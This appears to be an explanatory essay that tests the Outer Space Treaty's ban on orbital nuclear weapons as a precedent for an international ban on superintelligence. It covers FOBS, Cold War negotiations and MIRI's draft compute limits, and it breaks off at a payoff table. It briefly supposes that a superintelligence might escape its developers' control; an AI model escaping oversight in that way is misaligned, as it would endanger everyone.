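# Is the Outer Space Treaty a precedent for banning superintelligence before it is built?

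## What the treaty forbids, and the argument built on it

The Outer Space Treaty is the basis of international space law. It opened for signature in Washington, London and Moscow on 27 January 1967, during the Cold War, and came into force on 10 October. Most of its seventeen articles deal with matters other than weapons. Under them, every country may explore and use space, no country may claim the Moon, and states must help astronauts in distress and pay for damage their spacecraft cause. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's page *Outer Space Treaty*, maintained until April 2026, 116 states have ratified the treaty and 23 more have signed without ratifying. The parties include all the major spacefaring nations (Howells, *What is the Outer Space Treaty?*, 2024).

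Article IV of the treaty bans nuclear weapons from orbit. Some people who want governments to prohibit superintelligence, meaning AI that would surpass humans in nearly all cognitive tasks, cite this ban as proof that rival powers can outlaw a dangerous technology before it matures. Critics reply that the superpowers gave up something they hardly wanted, whereas armies and companies value advanced AI highly.

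The ban took about ten years to negotiate. The short history in the U.S. Department of State's *Treaty on Principles Governing the Activities of States* traces it to Western proposals of 1957. Until 1963, the Soviet Union would not agree to keep space peaceful unless the United States also gave up its missile bases abroad. On 17 October of that year, the UN General Assembly unanimously adopted Resolution 1884, a non-binding call on states not to station weapons of mass destruction in space. Both superpowers submitted draft treaties in June 1966. The American draft covered only the Moon and other celestial bodies, while the Soviet draft covered all of outer space, and the United States accepted the wider scope. Much of the rest of the treaty followed the Antarctic Treaty, an earlier agreement to keep a new region free of weapons and territorial rivalry.

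### The text of Article IV

In the article's first paragraph, states undertake "not to place in orbit around the Earth any objects carrying nuclear weapons" or other weapons of mass destruction, not to install such weapons on celestial bodies, and not to station them in outer space in any other way. The second paragraph covers only the Moon and other celestial bodies. States may use these only for peaceful purposes, which rules out military bases, weapons tests of any type and military manoeuvres, though soldiers may go there to do scientific work.

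The treaty sets no such general rule for orbit. A state may keep conventional weapons there, and it may fly satellites that spy or relay military orders. Ballistic missiles, including those with nuclear warheads, may pass through space on the way to their targets, as the Arms Control Association's *The Outer Space Treaty at a Glance* explains. The association also notes that the treaty mentions peaceful purposes so often that some analysts think it could be read as prohibiting all weapons in space. The wording weakens that reading, since the sentence that requires exclusively peaceful use names only the Moon and other celestial bodies. So does a 2008 proposal by Russia and China for a new treaty to keep all weapons out of orbit, which failed to win wide support, according to the Space.com article *Is it time for a new Outer Space Treaty?* The two governments would have had little reason to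 draft it if the 1967 treaty already banned those weapons.

A preemptive ban is a prohibition that states agree to before anyone has built or deployed the forbidden thing, but a weapon can be built without being deployed. Article IV, as worded, bans deployment. Its verbs are "place", "install" and "station", and nothing in it stops a state from designing a nuclear weapon for use in orbit, building it and storing it beside the launch pad.

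### What a ban on superintelligence would prohibit

The current proposals would ban building superintelligence. In late 2025 tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers can create it safely. That November, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, published a draft of what such a prohibition could look like. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China.

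Article I of their draft forbids parties to develop or deploy superintelligence, or to try to. The draft counts an AI as superintelligent if it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody can tell beforehand which systems would meet that definition, so the draft limits what goes into building them, mainly computation. It measures computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual arithmetic steps that go into training a model. Parties would prohibit training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup>. The upper limit is low enough that, by Scher and colleagues' count, between 50 and 100 models had already passed it by mid-2025.

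Owners of AI chips would have to keep any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 processors (about $500,000 worth in 2025) in a declared facility where inspectors can monitor it. Sixteen H100s need about a week to reach 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP and two years to reach 10<sup>24</sup>, so cheating with a small unmonitored cluster would be slow. The draft would also restrict research into better training methods and more efficient chips, because such advances would let developers do more with the computation still allowed. People could keep using existing models, and narrow applications such as self-driving cars would be exempt.

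Other calls for a ban are shorter. In September 2026, the campaigner Andrea Miotti urged governments to act "instead of waiting for another warning shot" in a TIME article titled *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (Miotti, 2026). The same month, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the US Congress, but it has not passed. The former defence secretary Des Browne wrote *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late* (2026) as a guest commentary for the British defence think tank RUSI. He proposes that Britain ban superintelligence at home and then gather a coalition of states for a global ban.

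### Who cites the treaty, and for what

The Outer Space Treaty enters this debate through online writing about AI risk. One version of the argument, from 2025, is a response to the belief that someone is bound to build artificial general intelligence, AI that matches the best humans in essentially every domain. Its evidence is a list of cases in which people held back from a dangerous technology or practice: the Biological Weapons Convention, the 1963 ban on nuclear tests in the atmosphere, geneticists' pause on some of their own experiments in the 1970s, the bans on human cloning, and the ban on nuclear weapons in orbit. On this account, the superpowers gave up obvious strategic advantages in space, although others dispute that orbital bombs would have been much use. Both sides feared fallout from a failed launch and wanted space exploration to stay peaceful, and a nuclear-armed satellite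 would have been fairly easy to detect.

This version has large caveats of its own. Limits on AI would probably be far harder to check than limits on missile silos or atmospheric tests. The same chips, algorithms and data are used in both harmless and dangerous projects, and the money and military advantage at stake may be far greater than in the earlier cases. Many of the successes also date from about 1963 to 1975, which may have been an unusually good time for agreements of this kind. The argument therefore supports only the modest claim that people have sometimes chosen restraint together, so nobody should call the arrival of such AI inevitable.

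Verity Harding, a researcher at the AI company DeepMind and a fellow at Cambridge, had already used the treaty differently, as a model for governing AI while the technology advances. In *Lessons from history* (Harding, 2020), she argues that governments managed to agree at a time of great tension and uncertainty by keeping the text short and leaving much unsettled, so that a political framework was in place before anyone walked on the Moon. She writes that the treaty "paved the way for safe innovation". She concedes that its drafters did not foresee cheap launches or companies with the reach of SpaceX, and that nobody can simply apply the lessons of the past to the present. She is a little hard on the drafters about companies, since Article VI makes each state responsible for what private bodies do in space and requires it to authorise and supervise them. That clause is useful to keep in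 mind for AI, which companies build.

Zia Khan of the Rockefeller Foundation raised a different difficulty when Quartz reported on Harding's essay. Rockets were rare in the 1960s, whereas algorithms are already everywhere in business. Khan also thought a first set of rules would soon be out of date, and wanted a standing body with the power to adjust them.

Harding bases her case on the treaty as a whole, which opens space to everyone and lets a powerful technology go ahead, while advocates of a ban rely on Article IV, which prohibits one kind of payload. A ban on training runs above a fixed size looks more like a rule against large rockets than a rule about payloads, and the treaty has no rule against large rockets.

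Scher and colleagues, who have drafted an actual ban, make little use of the treaty. In their article-by-article discussion of precedents, they cite the Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons as the precedent for stopping a new technology in advance. It forbids the use and transfer of lasers designed to cause permanent blindness, but they say even this falls short of what they need because it does not try to stop anyone from testing such a laser or making one by accident. They cite the Outer Space Treaty for its amendment and withdrawal procedures. States have never amended the treaty, and they can withdraw with a year's notice.

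In a talk a few months earlier, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher (2025) listed the American–Soviet nuclear agreements, the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the conventions on biological and chemical weapons, and the Montreal Protocol, which phased out the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. The Outer Space Treaty is not on the list. On the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI, *Wouldn’t some nations reject a ban?* also uses nuclear, biological and chemical weapons treaties as its precedents for monitoring and enforcement. Browne, in the RUSI commentary, argues from the nuclear age in general and from how narrowly the world has avoided disaster since 1945. A likely reason for these choices is that the MIRI draft depends on inspections. The START I treaty, with hundreds of on-site visits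 in its first few years, is a more useful precedent for inspections than the Outer Space Treaty.

### What kind of precedent, and the argument in full

People who call the treaty a precedent can mean different things. The weakest claim is that such agreements are possible, because rivals once agreed early to forgo a weapon. Scher and colleagues claim no more than this for their own examples, which in their view show that a plan "can be effectuated, not that it will be effective". Scher similarly told his audience that the point of the history is to answer people who find the idea crazy.

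Using the treaty as a causal model requires a stronger claim, that the causes of the 1967 ban (perhaps ease of detection, or a shared fear of accidents) would also produce a ban on superintelligence. Anyone who argues this has to show that those causes actually led to the 1967 ban and that they are present now.

Drafters can also use the treaty as a legal template, and for that purpose the motives behind it in the 1960s hardly matter. The MIRI draft, for example, keeps the Outer Space Treaty's one-year notice period for withdrawal. The treaty lets a state leave without giving a reason, but the draft would require it to cite extraordinary events that threaten its supreme interests, and to hand over or disable its large chip clusters before leaving.

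The dispute over superintelligence is mostly about the first two meanings. With its steps written out, the argument runs:

1. States agreed to the ban before the technology existed.
2. The ban made them forgo something they wanted.
3. They could check one another's compliance.
4. The ban has held.
5. Superintelligence is like nuclear weapons in orbit in these respects.

Therefore rival powers can agree to ban superintelligence before anyone builds it, and can make the ban last.

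Even the existence proof depends on more of these premises than it seems to. If the first is false, the treaty shows only that rivals can restrict a weapon they already know how to make. If the second is false, it shows only that they can agree to skip something neither of them wanted, which nobody doubted. If the third is false, and the superpowers signed with no means of checking compliance, the treaty is a more impressive existence proof, because it shows that trust or indifference can be enough, but a causal model built on easy detection fails. Reports that Russia is developing a nuclear weapon for use in space have cast doubt on the fourth.

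The fifth premise extends the argument from space to AI, and some of the best objections to that premise come from Scher, who advocates a ban. He points out that governments own nuclear weapons while private companies develop AI, that more useful AI systems tend to be more dangerous, and that the world does not yet see AI as dangerous in the way it sees nuclear or chemical weapons. There is also far more money in AI than there was in ozone-destroying chemicals. He puts the market for those chemicals at the time of the Montreal Protocol at around $10 billion and the value of Nvidia's stock in August 2025 at $4 trillion, though these figures measure different things and allow only a rough comparison.

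One of his contrasts favours a ban. A nuclear arsenal gives its owner an advantage over rivals, whereas a superintelligence that nobody can control would destroy its maker and everyone else. Browne likewise writes that no state has an interest in anyone developing one. If governments came to believe this, it would matter much less whether the superpowers gave up anything they valued in 1967, because a ban on superintelligence would not require a sacrifice either. Scher and colleagues judged that, as of mid-2025, the American and Chinese governments were not worried enough to agree to a halt.

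## Was it a ban on a technology that did not yet exist?

No state had put a nuclear weapon into orbit when the Outer Space Treaty opened for signature in January 1967, so in one sense the treaty did ban a technology that did not yet exist. But most of what such a weapon needed already existed. By 1963 both superpowers had exploded nuclear weapons in space. Soviet engineers had also landed a heavy satellite close to a chosen spot and begun designing a missile to carry a warhead into orbit.

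### What the superpowers could already do

The United States fired its first nuclear weapons in space in August and September 1958, less than a year after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite. *The Province of All Mankind* (Buono 2025), a history of American space diplomacy, traces these secret tests to the physicist Nicholas Christofilos, who predicted that the Earth's magnetic field would trap the electrons from an explosion in a shell around the planet, and that the shell might disable missiles flying through it. In the tests, the field did trap the electrons. The Soviet Union, which was working on a missile defence for Moscow, carried out four tests in space in 1961 and 1962.

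The largest test was Starfish Prime, on 9 July 1962, when the United States exploded a 1.4-megaton hydrogen bomb about 248 miles above the Pacific. In Hawaii, hundreds of miles away, streetlamps went out, telephones failed and burglar alarms rang. The explosion also added a thick layer of electrons to the natural radiation belts, and these electrons damaged the solar cells of at least six satellites, including a Soviet one and Britain's first. The British astronomer Bernard Lovell called the test an affront to the civilised world, and Soviet cosmonauts accused the Americans of sabotaging space. Less than a month after the test, President Kennedy asked officials whether more like it would rule out a journey to the Moon, and he wanted none that might endanger the next astronaut's flight.

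An orbital bomb also needs a rocket that can lift a warhead and a way to bring it down on its target. Around 1958 the RAND Corporation, a think tank that worked for the US Air Force, told Congress that bringing the warhead down on target was quite manageable if it had several thousand miles in which to descend. In August 1960 the Soviet Union orbited a 10,000-pound satellite carrying dogs, rats and mice, and recovered it within seven miles of the intended spot. Air Force general Donald Putt concluded that Soviet satellites could now deliver nuclear weapons anywhere on Earth.

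Putt had lobbied for American orbital weapons, which gave him a reason to see a threat. Roswell Gilpatric, Kennedy's deputy defence secretary, had the opposite motive because he was arguing that such weapons made no military sense. But in a September 1962 speech, he too said there was little doubt that either the United States or the Soviet Union could station nuclear weapons in orbit.

By then the Soviet Union had started work on what Americans later called a fractional orbital bombardment system (FOBS), a missile that would enter a low orbit and release its warhead before completing one circuit. Buono dates the first design to March 1961 and the second to April 1962. The Soviet government dropped both in 1965 in favour of a third, a modified version of its largest intercontinental missile. American work on orbital bombs never got past design studies.

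The treaty banned orbital bombs after the superpowers had the capability to build them, but before anyone had finished or deployed one. Building a force of armed satellites would have taken years and a great deal of money, but both governments believed they could do it. Buono reports that many scholars think the superpowers would never have signed the treaty if the technology to put weapons in space had been available, but that claim is too strong for orbital bombs.

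### From a Canadian proposal to a binding treaty

At the disarmament talks in Geneva in the spring of 1962, Canada's foreign minister, Howard Green, proposed a separate ban on nuclear weapons in space. Until then both superpowers had treated such a ban as part of general and complete disarmament, which was a remote prospect. Green had not consulted Washington, and a committee of American officials advised Kennedy to oppose the ban because it included no inspections. Kennedy asked whether the committee had considered a simple declaration, with each side checking the other by its own means. If nothing better was available, he wrote, this "might be in our interest".

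The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, objected that a ban would give the Soviet Union time to develop an orbital weapon in secret. The objection was fair, because a promise about where weapons may go does not stop anyone from working on them. In October 1962, Kennedy nevertheless approved the recommendation for a declaration. Carl Kaysen's *Memo to the Secretary of State* records the approval and Kennedy's wish to be told before anyone put the proposal forward. When American officials approached the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, on 17 October, he repeated the Soviet demand about American bases abroad.

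The Cuban missile crisis had begun that same week, and in Buono's account the narrow escape made all arms control more urgent. By the summer of 1963 the Soviet government had also stopped objecting to spy satellites, partly because its own had become useful. On 5 August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which prohibits nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water but allows them underground. In September Gromyko told the United Nations that the Soviet Union was ready to ban nuclear weapons from space, and on 17 October the General Assembly adopted Resolution 1884. Kennedy thought a resolution would avoid problems with Congress, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the negotiations. He had also prepared for the ban to fail by giving top priority that August to a weapon for destroying satellites.

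The treaty turned the resolution into a binding promise in January 1967. Buono notes that the Soviet military successfully tested FOBS two days before the signing. *Defense*, a November 1967 report in Time, counted eleven Soviet launches since September 1966 that had tried to bring a payload down before it completed an orbit. The tests began before the signing and continued after it.

### FOBS, the missile that the ban allowed

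The US defence secretary, Robert McNamara, made the Soviet tests public less than a month after the treaty came into force. In *News Conference of Secretary of Defense Robert S. McNamara*, McNamara (1967) explained that an ordinary intercontinental missile follows an arc that peaks at about 800 miles. A FOBS missile would instead enter an orbit only about 100 miles up, where some American early-warning radars would not detect it. About three minutes and 500 miles from the target, a rocket engine would slow the warhead so that it dropped out of orbit. Until then the defender could not tell where it would land. The flight could also be up to ten minutes shorter. But the warhead would be smaller and much less accurate, so McNamara thought FOBS was useful mainly against bombers on the ground, which need warning to take off.

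A reporter asked whether the Soviet Union had agreed to keep weapons out of space. McNamara answered that it had agreed not to place warheads "in full orbit", and that a fractional orbit therefore did not violate the agreement.

Some of the government's advisers thought this reasoning was wrong. Edward Welsh, who ran the staff of the president's space council, pointed out the next day that Article IV does not mention a full orbit. Welsh wrote that a spacecraft is in orbit as soon as it has the height and speed to go all the way round, even if it then comes down early. On this reading, a FOBS missile with a nuclear warhead would break the treaty as soon as it reached orbit. Spurgeon Keeny of the White House staff agreed with McNamara's conclusion but gave better reasons for it. He pointed out that there was no evidence that the test vehicles carried warheads, and that the treaty does not prohibit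 developing or testing a system that could carry them. Keeny also argued that the article was meant to stop states from keeping bombs overhead in peacetime as a threat, whereas FOBS would stay on the ground until a war began, like any other missile.

The State Department settled the official US position in a telegram to all its posts on 10 November. The department said that even a FOBS test with a live warhead would not violate the treaty, because the warhead would not complete an orbit. It also said that the treaty allowed states to deploy space weapons at bases on the ground. The United States had no plans for its own FOBS, but would not consider itself constrained by the treaty if its plans changed.

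The Space Review's *Bombs in orbit?* attributes this lenient reading mostly to the Johnson administration's need for Soviet cooperation to finish the Non-Proliferation Treaty. That may well explain the ruling on live warheads, which is hard to reconcile with the text. But Keeny's narrower point follows from the wording of Article IV, which restricts only where weapons are placed. American officials read the treaty strictly when a plan did involve keeping weapons in orbit. In June 1967, after press reports that the Pentagon wanted a nuclear-armed missile defence in orbit, the State Department concluded internally that such a system would violate the treaty.

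The Soviet Union deployed 18 FOBS launchers from 1968 and later deactivated them, according to The Space Review's *FOBS, MOBS, and the reality of the Article IV nuclear weapons prohibition*. The Soviets never put a warhead into orbit. They most likely gave FOBS up because American warning systems removed its one advantage, surprise, leaving a less accurate missile with a smaller warhead. White House staff had disagreed about how large that advantage was. In early November 1967, Robert Ginsburgh suggested that the Soviet Union might open an attack with FOBS, using nuclear explosions overhead to keep American missiles in their silos. Keeny replied that a new over-the-horizon radar network had already detected 105 of 109 launches, and that satellites able to spot the heat of a launch would follow in 1970. Ginsburgh's *Further Thoughts on FOBS* (1967) pointed out that the radars had caught only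 13 of 18 night launches of a comparable missile. Ginsburgh still thought FOBS could make the years until mid-1970 more dangerous, but expected better detection after that. SALT II, an arms treaty that the superpowers signed in 1979 but the US Senate never approved, banned fractional orbital missiles by name.

### Why a ban on superintelligence has to start earlier

A rule about placement can work for nuclear weapons because a warhead in storage does no harm until somebody launches it. People who want superintelligence banned believe that building the system is dangerous, since it might escape its developers' control before they release it. They would see no protection in a rule modelled on Article IV, because it would let a company train a superintelligence and keep it in its own data centre.

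Article I of the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues forbids parties to develop superintelligence or to carry out activities that "materially advance" toward it. The draft also presumes that anyone who trains a model beyond the limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence, so inspectors would not have to prove intent. Scher and colleagues want to stop development before a dangerous system exists because afterwards governments would have to control how people run it as well as how they train new ones, which would take more invasive measures.

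They restrict research for a similar reason. By their figures, the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls about threefold each year. If that continued, after three years a training run of the permitted size could do what once took a run 27 times as large. The Outer Space Treaty has no comparable restriction on research. It allowed Soviet engineers to keep improving FOBS, which did the United States little harm because the resulting weapon was poor, but allowing continued improvements to AI could do far more harm.

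The dispute over FOBS also suggests that broad wording may not be enough. Article IV prohibits stationing nuclear weapons in space "in any other manner", but the Johnson administration still read it narrowly when it wanted something else from Moscow. Under an AI agreement, a developer might stop a training run just below the limit and then improve the model by further training. Scher and colleagues address this with a separate, lower limit on further training of finished models, but they cannot ensure that Washington or Beijing would declare a breach if doing so endangered another deal.

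The 1963 test ban is a somewhat closer parallel than Article IV, because it restricted a step in developing weapons. Scher and colleagues cite the 1974 treaty that capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons as a precedent for numerical limits on training. But both agreements came long after the first nuclear weapons were built.

Advocates can reasonably reply that a ban does not have to come before every sign of danger to count as early. The history of space gives them some support. Moltz, in *Breaking the Deadlock on Space Arms Control*, argues that the damage from the nuclear tests made even enthusiasts for space weapons hesitate, and that the agreements that followed stopped harmful activities before rival states could take them up. On this view, the warning came in 1962 and governments acted on it in time. They could do the same with AI by treating the failures of today's systems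 as the warning and stopping before anyone builds a superintelligence.

This shows that early action need not depend on foresight alone. It is weaker evidence that governments would act early enough on AI. Starfish Prime was a warning about nuclear explosions in space, which the test ban addressed. An unexploded bomb in orbit adds no radiation, so the link from that warning to Article IV is weaker than Moltz's account suggests. The missile crisis and the new tolerance of spy satellites probably mattered at least as much.

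The superpowers also had time. They took fifteen months after Starfish Prime to agree on a non-binding resolution and four and a half years to sign a treaty. They could tolerate the delay because a rival that built an orbital bomb would have gained little until it had launched many of them. The space powers went from speeches to a resolution to a treaty, and Scher and colleagues similarly propose to reach their ban in stages, starting with transparency and confidence-building. But they also say that nobody can reliably predict when an AI system will become dangerous, so nobody can say whether there are four and a half years to complete the stages.

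## Did the superpowers give up anything they wanted?

The superpowers gave up less than admirers of the treaty suggest. American officials had called orbital bombs a poor weapon since 1955, two years before the first satellite, and a classified study reached the same conclusion three months before Resolution 1884. But the Joint Chiefs wanted to keep the option open, and one leading strategist thought such bombs might make a surprise attack less likely. Washington and Moscow gave up an option that might have become valuable later.

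### Why most experts rejected the weapon

A satellite in low orbit passes near any one city only occasionally because the Earth turns beneath it, whereas a missile in a silo is always within range. An attacker who wants to hit many places at once therefore needs far more satellites than targets.

In July 1963, American intelligence agencies estimated what it would cost the Soviet Union to keep weapons in orbit, in a paper on Soviet intentions that the State Department later published, *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–9–63, July 15* (1963). To be able to strike some 10 to 25 American targets within an hour or two, the Soviet Union would need 80 to 200 armed satellites in orbit, which would cost $4–12 billion to set up and as much again every year. The agencies estimated that it was then spending $6–6.5 billion a year on all its long-range bombers, missiles and missile submarines.

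A smaller force of 10 to 25 weapons would need several hours to strike, because each satellite had to come within range of its target. Over five years, it would cost more than five times as much as the same number of land-based missiles in hardened silos. About half of its warheads would miss by more than 5 to 10 nautical miles. The agencies expected orbital weapons to remain slower to react, less reliable and more vulnerable than land-based missiles until at least 1970.

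American officials had doubted the value of orbital weapons for years before the treaty. In 1958 President Eisenhower's science advisers told the public that satellite bombers would be "clumsy and ineffective ways of doing a job" (quoted in Gallagher and Steinbruner, *Reconsidering the Rules for Space Security*). Buono reports in *The Province of All Mankind* that the CIA judged in 1962 that an orbital weapon would have minimal effectiveness in the near term, though it thought Moscow might launch one as propaganda. The Pentagon's research chief, Harold Brown, and its systems analysts also preferred ordinary missiles. According to *The History of US Anti-Satellite Weapons*, they also worried about how to control orbital bombs and keep them safe.

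Gilpatric made the official view public in a speech in September 1962. Realtime1960s' *U.S. Claims No Interest in Orbiting Thermonuclear Weapons* quotes him as saying that putting nuclear weapons in orbit "is just not rational military strategy for either side in the foreseeable future". He added that nothing would do more to provoke a Soviet programme than an American one. The White House had approved the speech, which was part of a campaign to present American activity in space as peaceful, so by itself it is weak evidence of what officials believed. The intelligence estimate is better evidence because it was written for other officials and did not have to reassure anyone.

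President Kennedy went further than Gilpatric at a press conference on 9 October 1963, saying that the United States would not put nuclear weapons in orbit whatever the Soviet Union did. If he meant it, the ban did not change what the United States would do.

Soviet motives are harder to establish, but Gromyko's demand that the United States give up its bases abroad is a clue. The intelligence agencies thought that if the Soviet Union orbited a bomb, it might offer to take the bomb down in exchange for an end to American spy satellites. In 1963 the Soviet government agreed to the ban and got neither concession.

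### Who wanted to keep the option

The Joint Chiefs feared that the Soviet Union would develop orbital bombs in secret. In 1962 they also objected that a ban would hamper American military programmes in space and set a precedent for arms control without inspections. Only the fear of secret development depends on orbital bombs being worth having. But the Chiefs believed that progress might soon make orbital bombs competitive with missiles on land and in submarines. The intelligence agencies did not expect this before the end of the decade.

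The Chiefs still had some interest a year later. The US State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation, October 8, among Committee of Principals*, the minutes of a meeting of senior officials, records General Hamlett explaining that the Chiefs had wished to reserve the right to orbit small nuclear weapons. The likely use was missile defence. Paul Nitze of the Defense Department said that nobody had a clear idea why the United States needed to leave this open. Secretary of State Dean Rusk replied that the government should not enter into the ban unless it covered all nuclear weapons, and Hamlett agreed. The Chiefs probably did not want the weapon badly, since they dropped it in the course of one meeting.

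Some Air Force officers were keener, and in 1958 generals Curtis LeMay and Donald Putt called for immediate research on orbital bombing. The deputy defence secretary, Donald Quarles, rebuked the Air Force and forbade it to include such weapons in its plans, although preliminary studies went on. Supporters claimed that a bomb already in orbit could reach its target within minutes, would be hard to find and hit, and would need few people on the ground. Two Air Force engineers answered the objection about cost by saying that the ancient Egyptians had spent a large part of their national income on pyramids.

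Thomas Schelling, an economist and one of the founders of arms control theory, made a more careful case in his chapter on bombardment satellites in *Outer space in world politics*, a collection edited by Goldsen (1963). In Buono's account, Schelling blamed the public outcry against these weapons on intellectual laziness. He did not expect them to replace bombers, land-based missiles or submarines, but he argued that a country that also had them would be harder to disarm in a surprise attack, and that an enemy who knew this would be less tempted to try. Schelling also thought that people had turned the ban into a test of whether the superpowers were serious about disarmament. He compared this to someone giving up smoking to prove his resolve, and sticking to it even after learning that smoking is good for him.

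The argument is sound, but it shows only that orbital bombs might have had some use. By 1963 the superpowers were already protecting their ability to strike back by putting missiles in submarines and hardened silos, which cost much less than orbital bombs would have.

The bombs would also have frightened people. The 1963 estimate compared an orbiting warhead to a sword of Damocles, which would seem to hang over everyone's head as missiles on the ground do not. According to the estimate, Soviet leaders might want that effect after their humiliation over Cuba, but would have to weigh it against foreign resentment and a probable American programme in reply. It put the chance of a Soviet launch within the next year or two at less than even.

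US officials kept open the option of putting weapons in orbit. McNamara told Congress early in 1963 that if a warhead in space ever offered a military advantage, the United States wanted to be able to put one there quickly. An interdepartmental committee took a similar position in the US State Department's *Planning Implications for National Security of Outer Space in the 1970s*, written from the perspective of 1963. The committee favoured a ban, but it wanted to reconsider deployment if the United States developed an orbital weapon that promised to change the military situation radically in its favour, unless a binding agreement prevented it. It did not foresee such a weapon.

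The 1967 treaty was binding, so it did take away an option that officials had been careful to keep. That loss was real but small, far less than the "obvious strategic advantages" that, according to one version of the argument, the superpowers gave up.

### What Washington got in return

The United States cared far more about spy satellites than about orbital bombs. The Soviet Union was a closed country, and American aircraft could no longer photograph it safely after Soviet air defences shot down a U-2 in May 1960. In May 1962 Kennedy ordered a review of the space negotiations, and his order, reprinted in *National Security Action Memorandums (NSAM)*, cited the great importance of satellite reconnaissance to national security. The CIA feared that Soviet negotiators would try to attach a ban on spy satellites to any ban on orbital bombs.

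The superpowers did not give up anything they wanted. At the meeting of 8 October 1963, Rusk said that the Soviet government seemed to be tacitly accepting reconnaissance, and the CIA's representative replied that reconnaissance had been his agency's only problem with the ban. Buono calls Soviet acceptance the biggest prize. The resolution also helped American diplomats distinguish "aggressive" satellites, which carried bombs, from other military satellites. The treaty then made the tacit acceptance firmer. Gallagher and Steinbruner write that the United States accepted a package of obligations, including liability for damage, to gain a legal right to fly reconnaissance satellites over other countries without their permission.

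This may not have been much of a bargain. When Charles de Gaulle asked about cameras on Soviet satellites in 1960, Khrushchev told him that he objected to flights by aircraft, not satellites. Soviet diplomats kept protesting in public for three more years, but by 1963 Moscow probably no longer minded satellite photography much. In return for accepting it, Moscow got an American promise not to do something the United States had no plans to do.

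The treaty let both superpowers keep the valuable uses of space technology and ban orbital bombs, which had little value. The MIRI draft would similarly leave people free to use existing models and narrow applications. But developers may well get closer to superintelligence by improving the models they already sell, whereas improving a spy satellite's camera does not lead to an orbital bomb.

### Do other early bans fit the pattern?

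People who debate AI risk online have had much the same argument. One participant listed things that governments had banned before anyone did them, including nuclear weapons in space and on the seabed, territorial claims and mining in Antarctica, human cloning and possibly blinding lasers. Another replied that the space treaties had made no difference because the generals had never wanted the weapons. A submarine can get close to its target unseen. An enemy must use hundreds of warheads to destroy missile silos but could shoot down a satellite with a conventional weapon.

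The list's author answered that missiles in low orbit did offer an advantage, citing the Fractional Orbital Bombardment System (FOBS), and that blinding lasers were ready for use when governments banned them. The author also denied claiming that a ban on advanced AI would be easy or closely comparable to the listed cases, and accepted that a serious study might find that nothing remotely like such a ban had ever happened.

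FOBS is a poor example for the list's author. The Soviet Union did want it, and the 1967 treaty did not stop it.

Blinding lasers are a better example. Human Rights Watch reported in 1995 that British ground troops had received protective goggles in the Gulf War because of concern about Russian-made lasers in Iraqi hands, so armies took the weapon seriously. The sceptic's reply was that soldiers can still shoot people, which is easier and works better. The seabed treaty is easier to explain by low value, because a nuclear missile fixed to the ocean floor can do little that a submarine cannot. Antarctic mining is less clear. According to the list's author, governments were close to agreeing on how much each could mine when they decided to ban it altogether. Some of them evidently thought the minerals might be worth having, although nobody had a mine there yet.

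Low value is therefore a slightly too simple explanation. In most of these cases the parties kept a legal substitute that did the same job at least as well, such as a missile in a silo, a submarine, a rifle or a mine on another continent. Human cloning is an exception, probably better explained by moral revulsion. Under a ban on superintelligence, the substitute would be today's AI. That would be a poor substitute if superintelligence could do things that weaker systems cannot, and both its enthusiasts and the people who fear it believe it could.

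### Does hindsight make the weapons look worthless?

In *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), the researcher Matthijs Maas argues that people remember the dangerous weapons that states built and forget the ones they dropped. He warns that when people do come across an abandoned project, they tend to assume that it could never have worked and that governments would otherwise have raced to build it. His examples of restraint include radiological weapons, Edward Teller's plans for a 10-gigaton bomb, and most of the 30 or so nuclear weapons programmes that states started or considered. Some ended because of cost or doubts about feasibility, but others because of infighting, treaty commitments or public pressure.

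Maas's point is a fair warning about lists of early bans in general, but it applies less to orbital bombs. The unfavourable judgments of 1955, 1958, 1962 and 1963 all came before the treaty, and most came before the resolution was in prospect, so hindsight cannot explain them. The 1963 estimate did warn that predicting weapons decisions many years ahead was extremely hazardous. Maas's point applies best to that uncertainty, since governments gave up the chance that the experts were wrong about orbital bombs.

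Maas does not think his history makes a ban on AI likely. He writes that past restraint was easier when a technology took a long time to develop, with uncertain benefits and nothing profitable to sell along the way, when a single institution controlled it, or when the public disliked it. These conditions are weaker or absent for AI. He adds that AI lacks many of the features that helped states agree on weapons bans.

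An orbital bomb would have earned nothing, but AI already brings in large revenues. In an October 2026 review of 18 months of AI forecasts, Benjamin Todd put the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at about $100 billion by July. A ban might leave in use the models that produce most of this revenue, but it would stop the growth that investors have paid for. Some opponents of a long pause compare the problem to tax havens, which survive because any country can profit by undercutting the others.

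The military difference may matter even more. The American planners of 1963 wanted to reconsider the ban if a weapon ever seemed likely to change the military situation radically in their favour. They could accept a ban because they saw no such weapon coming. Many people in government and industry expect advanced AI to be such a weapon.

### What if nobody can control it?

Advocates of a ban such as Scher and Browne reply that nobody would gain from a superintelligence that its maker could not control. If they are right, superintelligence is like the orbital bomb in that countries would lose little by giving it up.

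Governments are unlikely to be certain either way. A simple example, with invented numbers, shows how much their uncertainty matters. Suppose that two rivals each decide whether to build. If both hold back, each gets 3. If one builds alone and keeps control, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. If both build, each gets 1. But any building at all carries a probability *p* of catastrophe, which gives both sides −10 instead. On average, one side can then expect:

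| Its choice | If the other holds back | If the other builds |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 3 | −10*p* |
| Build | 5 − 15*p* | 1 − 11*p* |

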